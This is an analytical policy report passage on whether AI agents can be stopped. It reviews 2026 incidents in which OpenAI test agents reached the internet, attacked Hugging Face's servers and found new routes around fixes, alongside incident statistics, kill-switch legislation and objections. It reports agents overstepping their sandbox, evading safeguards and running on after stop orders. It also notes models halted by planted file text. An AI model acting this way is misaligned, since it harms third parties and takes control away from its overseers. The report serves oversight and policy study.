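Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated bypass. It then restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. OpenAI also fixed the known problem before restarting its evaluations, two days after shutting down the compromised server, but its agents then found another route within about a day. Anthropic's longer pause gave it more time to look for other weaknesses, though training a classifier against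 one bypass doesn't show that no others exist.

| Case | First harmful action | Detection | Decision | Halt | What went on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June | Not to stop, 27 June; to stop, 5 July | 5 July | Agents reached the internet again by 8 July |
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 to 13 July | 11 to 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | Agents kept running at OpenAI |
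| OpenAI's research systems | By 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | By 17:37 | From 17:37 | One copy of a related model ran until 29 July |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None shown, according to Anthropic | Before 12 June | 12 June, by the US government | 12 June | Customers kept their harnesses and credentials |

### How long harm goes unnoticed

OpenAI took twelve days to connect its agents with activity outside its network. The TechRadar article lists longer delays for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, from 72 days to about four months. These figures do not all measure the same thing, because a company may detect a breach long before it notifies anyone or confirms the details. Only the 72 days, when nobody noticed a false tip to the Philadelphia police, is clearly a delay in detection.

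Delays this long make the speed of the stop command almost irrelevant. If an agent does harm for 72 days before anyone notices, cutting the time the stop command takes from an hour to a minute shortens the period of harm by less than 0.1 per cent. Some harmful acts also finish immediately. By the time anyone found the false tip, it had already been sent, and stopping the agent would only have prevented it from sending another.

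Part of the difficulty is the volume of data that evaluations produce. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Satter and colleagues that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. One source also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether those cases were linked to the July attack.

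Timing may also have played a part. OpenAI's three alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came at weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Four cases are too few to show a pattern, but agents work at the same rate all week, while most companies have far fewer people on duty at weekends to notice them.

### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

A few well-documented cases can show how a stop fails, but not how often. Perez has tried to measure the frequency by having two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, under rules he fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 of the incidents, and in roughly 80 per cent of those (about 970) there was no stop.

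Where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did, he looked at what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional. If a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation, for example, its owner can easily switch it off, but the person accused may have no power to make the owner do so. For physical harms and for agentic systems, the missing element was mostly technical, meaning that people lacked a working way to halt the system. (These findings are from the version of 4 October 2026. Press accounts of the first version describe the split differently.)

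The July attack fits this division only in part. Hugging Face could block the agents on its own servers but had no technical means to reach the harness at OpenAI, which matches the finding for agentic systems. On 27 June, however, OpenAI had the means to stop the run and staff on call to advise on it, but they misjudged what the evidence required. Perez's wider theory allows for this, because he treats what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts as separate from technical means and legal authority.

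The 80 per cent figure covers only incidents that caused harm. It excludes agents that people stopped before they did any, so it doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI systems fail. Suppose that 1,000 agents misbehave and people stop 900 of them in time. The other 100 cause harm, and people eventually stop 20 of those. A collection of harmful incidents would show no stop in 80 per cent of cases, even though people had stopped 92 per cent of the agents.

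Selective reporting can also push the figure the other way. Incident collections leave out harm that nobody notices, and nobody will have stopped the systems behind it. Journalists and companies report some kinds of failure more readily than others. Not every AI system is an agent with a task in progress. If someone publishes a fake video, the model that made it has already finished, so "no stop" means something different there than it does for an agent that spends an hour deleting files.

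Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of one, and setting the rules beforehand prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the result. But agreement between the models shows only that they interpreted the reports in the same way. If a news article leaves out that an engineer killed the process, both models will probably record, incorrectly, that no stop happened. What was missing is even harder to code than whether a stop happened, because the model has to infer from a written account what people could have done. The broad contrast between kinds of harm is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since such omissions would affect every category to some extent.

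Better incident records would help more than better coding. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Its proposal is about why agents misbehave, but the same log could record when staff noticed, who decided to stop the agent and when its last task ended. If companies also logged the agents they stopped before any harm was done, researchers could calculate how often a stop works.

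## Why are there so few documented answers, and would new laws produce them?

Several obstacles could plausibly explain why organisations publish so little about whether they can stop an AI agent. There is evidence that most of these obstacles exist, but it is an inference that they keep companies from testing a stop or publishing the result. A legal duty could overcome several of them, but some proposed laws would require a company to have a way to stop an agent without specifying how anyone would check that it works.

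### Guidance written for attacks

Much of the guidance that security teams follow in an emergency assumes that somebody is attacking the organisation. The main US example is SP 800-61, NIST's incident response guide, which Nelson described at a NIST workshop in May 2026 as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. The roles he listed for AI in such incidents include the victim of an attack and the deceiver, as when an attacker uses a model to write more convincing phishing messages. An agent that pays the wrong supplier through its own mistake fits neither role.

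NIST has not decided how serious this gap is. Its workshop invitation described AI systems as both targets and sources of risk, and said that dealing with them might require new methods. In its slides, NIST asked participants whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. NIST also plans separate work on misuse and malfunction, according to the slides. That work would concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so a case such as an agent paying a cleaning firm six weeks late might get little attention.

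In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a guidebook for extending traditional incident response to AI failures. It warned that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and recommended that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. With such a plan, the invoice company's finance director could order a stop without first understanding the fault.

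The gap in the guidance is well documented, but it only partly explains why there are so few answers. The general standards cover errors as well as attacks. SOC 2 has companies watch for errors, and serious software errors can trigger automatic disabling under SP 800-53. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers of Amazon Web Services, offered a simpler explanation in his abstract for the workshop, which NIST (2026) published. He wrote that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans, and he called the traditional frameworks proven. If he is right, many companies could start testing with the guidance they already have. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gives no figures for it in the abstract.

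### Different meanings of "kill switch"

When California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on an AI kill switch in September 2026, he said the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

The bills show the same variety. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the US Congress, would require developers to maintain several abilities. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists refusing new requests, cutting off users, reducing a system's computing power, disabling one capability and shutting the model down completely. A company that only slowed a model down and a company that shut one down completely could both truthfully report a successful intervention.

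This confusion may discourage testing, but that is an inference and probably a weak one. A company can time its own drill without a shared measure, and European trading firms test their kill functionality every year under a rule that gives no time limit beyond "immediately". The lack of a shared measure better explains why survey answers are so hard to compare than why companies have published no drills.

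### Nobody controls the whole stop path

Suppose the invoice company rents its model from a provider, runs the harness on a cloud host's machines and connects the agent to a vendor's accounting software. The provider can cut off the model, the host can switch off the machine, the vendor can cancel tasks in its own queue, and the company can withdraw the agent's credentials. A complete drill needs all four to take part, but the company can give orders only to its own staff. The vendor may have thousands of customers and little reason to join each one's drill.

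Perez considers this division of control one of the main differences between agents and older machines, because stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. The July 2026 attack is a documented example, in which Hugging Face controlled only its own servers and OpenAI controlled the harness.

The effect on testing is again an inference, but a fairly strong one. If each party tests only its own part, all of them can report success even though nobody has tested the handovers between them. That would explain why there is so little documentation of what happens to delegated tasks, but not why companies publish so little about the parts they control.

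### Disruption, liability and attackers

A live drill interrupts work, and a badly timed one can do damage. Managers may well avoid drills for this reason, but the published figures on testing show only whether companies have tested stopping an agent, not why some haven't. Disruption also can't be the whole explanation, because a drill with a test agent and forty payments of a penny each would hardly interrupt anything.

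Fear of liability became easier to understand in November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, as reported in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In such a suit, it would help the plaintiff to have a record showing, for example, that agents took forty minutes to stop in a drill and that the company kept running them unchanged. The lawyers who advise clients to bring incident investigations under legal privilege are concerned about the same kind of risk. But a company without any record is exposed too, since a plaintiff can argue that it never checked. The lawsuit and the legal advice are documented, but it is an inference that they lead companies to skip or hide drills.

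Publishing a failed drill could also help attackers. If a company reveals that its accounts system accepts revoked tokens for up to an hour, a thief knows how long a stolen token will remain useful. That justifies withholding such details until the company has fixed the fault, but it is a poor reason to withhold the date of the drill, how long the stop took or whether it succeeded. Anthropic has disclosed that half of its simulated attacks escaped its monitor in every trial, so at least one developer accepts that it can publish failures.

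### Slow standards

According to Nelson, NIST published SP 800-61 in 2004, its second revision in 2012 and its third in 2025. The 13 years between the last two revisions is a long gap for guidance on software that may change every few months. NIST's plans to revise the publication again for AI are still at an early stage.

But guidance doesn't have to take this long. The US agencies issued their key practices less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A company can also test before a standard arrives. Like most of the other obstacles, the delay matters mainly to a company that has no pressing reason to test.

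### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

A legal duty would give companies a reason to document their answers, but few laws impose one. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how several parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The forty include voluntary documents such as ISO/IEC 42001, so the share of actual laws with binding requirements on stopping is higher than seven in forty.

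Perez finds that the US Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI. State AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. Older safety law was sometimes more exact. In 1893 Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that a train's engineer "can control its speed", which at least established who must be able to slow the train.

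The table compares four measures that do address stopping: one law, one vetoed bill, one pending bill and one set of recommendations.

| Measure | Status | Who would check the stop | Against what | Who would see the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, but the duty does not apply yet | The provider itself, for most high-risk systems | A halt "in a safe state" | Regulators who request the documentation |
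| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | The developer, with an annual audit | A capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" | The state attorney general, on request |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 | The developer, with federal checks after an emergency order | Rules that the Department of Homeland Security would write | The department |
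| California's recommendations of November 2026 | Not binding, with legislation in draft | Licensed independent verifiers | State standards still to be written | State regulators, without redactions |

### The EU's stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a "high-risk" system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act defines high-risk systems largely by their use, and assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the high-risk uses. The article would therefore probably apply to an agent that refuses credit to sole traders, but not to one that only pays invoices.

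The reference to a safe state makes this more demanding than a duty to end a process. An agent that halts between sending a payment and recording it has arguably not reached a safe state. But Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. It is also unclear whether "the system" includes a task the agent has delegated to another company.

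A harmonised standard could supply some of these answers. European standards bodies write such standards at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The Commission's request covers human oversight. If the standard includes a time limit and a test with live tasks, providers will have strong reason to run that test. But if it requires only a clearly marked button, a screenshot could be enough to show compliance.

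None of this is urgent for providers. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission said it proposed the delay partly because the supporting standards were not ready. Even after those dates, most providers will assess their own systems and keep the results in technical documentation, which regulators can request but customers and the public have no general right to see.

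### California, from SB 1047 to a verified switch

California came close to a shutdown law in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, would have required developers to build the capability for a full shutdown before they began training a large model. It would also have required annual compliance audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. But a developer can show that it has a shutdown capability more easily than it can show a completed shutdown, and an auditor might have accepted a design document as evidence.

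Newsom vetoed the bill. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he revived parts of it by executive order two years later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, told a state agency to advise by 16 November on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of several changes to the law, but does not itself require anyone to build a switch. One of the changes would require a kill switch for frontier models and have an independent organisation verify its "efficacy" on an "ongoing" basis. This wording comes closer to asking for a stand-down drill than the EU's "stop" button or SB 1047's capability for a full shutdown, because "efficacy" concerns whether the switch works and "ongoing" means that one successful test in the first year would not be enough.

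The resulting recommendations use looser language. The California governor's office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down models and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters describes a requirement that developers of large systems demonstrate they can shut down their models. The difference could matter a great deal once lawmakers settle the text, because a verifier can approve a protocol by reading it, while a demonstration requires one person to order the shutdown and another to observe what happens.

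Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The experts who advised the state therefore want California to license verifiers and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

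Under the proposals, verifiers would give state regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Customers might still not see those findings. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. If lawmakers treat the verifiers' findings the same way, only the state will learn from them how long each developer takes to shut down a model, even though other companies depend on those models.

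Real shutdowns would produce evidence too. After every emergency order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. Its investigation could establish when each part of a shutdown took effect, which a developer's own account may leave out. But the state would presumably issue such orders rarely, and a handful of cases would not show how reliable shutdowns are.

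The recommendations also concern only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. They would not require the invoice company to test anything or its suppliers to cancel delegated tasks. The company might learn from them that its provider can withdraw a model, but not whether its own method of stopping the agent works.

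Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". A new law would still need verifiers, and Newsom's September order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for organisations applying to become one. Independently verified results are therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027.

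### The bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The sponsors say the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

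According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply only if training the system took more than $100 million worth of computing and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that broke the rules would face fines of up to $2 million for each day, and up to ten times as much if it disobeyed an emergency order. Fines of this size would give companies ample reason to have a working switch, since a company at the revenue threshold would lose a full year's revenue from the system after 250 days at the lower rate or 25 days at the higher one.

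It is less certain that the bill would produce test results. According to Anadolu Agency, federal officials would check compliance after an emergency order through audits, operational data, inspections and forensic reviews. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. These checks would produce good evidence about a real stop, but only after an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write detailed rules, and could use them to require regular drills.

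The bill's definition of a reportable incident may leave out both failed drills and the breach that inspired the bill. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, but the bill might still not cover an unreleased model. A stand-down drill is a structured test, so a developer that ran one and found that its agents kept working for an hour would probably not have to report the failure as a covered incident.

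Other proposals are less developed. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would have NIST write guidelines for organisations on finding their agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding which uses to accept. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it could apply to ordinary companies that use agents. How much evidence it produced would depend on whether NIST included a test of stopping an agent and whether anyone had to follow the guidelines. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill in September. Congress had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill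 switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices and how the companies respond to the risks they detect. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new requirements for third-party audits and incident reporting, which could block much of what California is planning. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, but no bill text had followed a week later.

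The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. An auditor could choose to watch a shutdown, but the accord is not legally enforceable.

Recent experience suggests that the more demanding proposals will struggle to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A law that mirrors industry practice would require stand-down drills only if companies were already running them. But the study predates the Hugging Face breach, and lawmakers in both parties have since proposed shutdown powers.

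### Objections to a mandated switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to a kill switch law in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026). He accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion.

Part of the reply is that each developer would keep control of its own systems and carry out any order itself, so the bill doesn't create a universal switch. Homeland Security would have no direct access to a developer's servers. Anthropic withdrew two models in June on the day the government ordered it to act, which suggests that a developer can obey such an order quickly. But Thierer's doubt about speed is well founded in cases like the July attack. When the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, officials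 could not have known which company to order to stop them, because OpenAI didn't know either. Developers also can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run on their own machines. A duty on each large developer is therefore practical, but it would leave some systems that no one could stop.

Attackers could also target the switch itself. Anyone who could forge an emergency order might shut down a service that hospitals or banks rely on. In experiments, some models have already halted because of a sentence planted in a file. Leaving the controls with separate companies avoids a single point of attack, but each company still needs a secure way to receive orders and confirm who sent them. A tester can check this in a drill by sending one genuine order and one forgery, and seeing whether the staff act only on the genuine one.

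Thierer also expects officials to misuse the power. The June withdrawal gives this worry some support, since the government disclosed no specific security finding to justify its directive. But the government issued that directive without any law on stopping AI. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as they follow a fair and transparent process set by statute. A well-drafted law could restrain officials as well as empower them. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to be proportionate to the incident. California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent threat and the least restrictive measure that would remove it. Its orders would take effect at once, but developers could challenge them in court, and the state would have to lift them once the danger had passed.

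Thierer's remaining objection, which bears most directly on the shortage of evidence, is that companies will do only what the rule requires, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". This risk is serious if the rule requires only that a switch exist, because a developer that had never tested its switch could truthfully claim to comply, just like one that drills every month. The risk would be smaller if developers had to measure and publish how long they take to stop their agents. A company that could halt its agents and their delegated tasks in four minutes would then have an advantage over one that took forty, and a reason to do better than the minimum. If only regulators saw the figures, much of that advantage would disappear.
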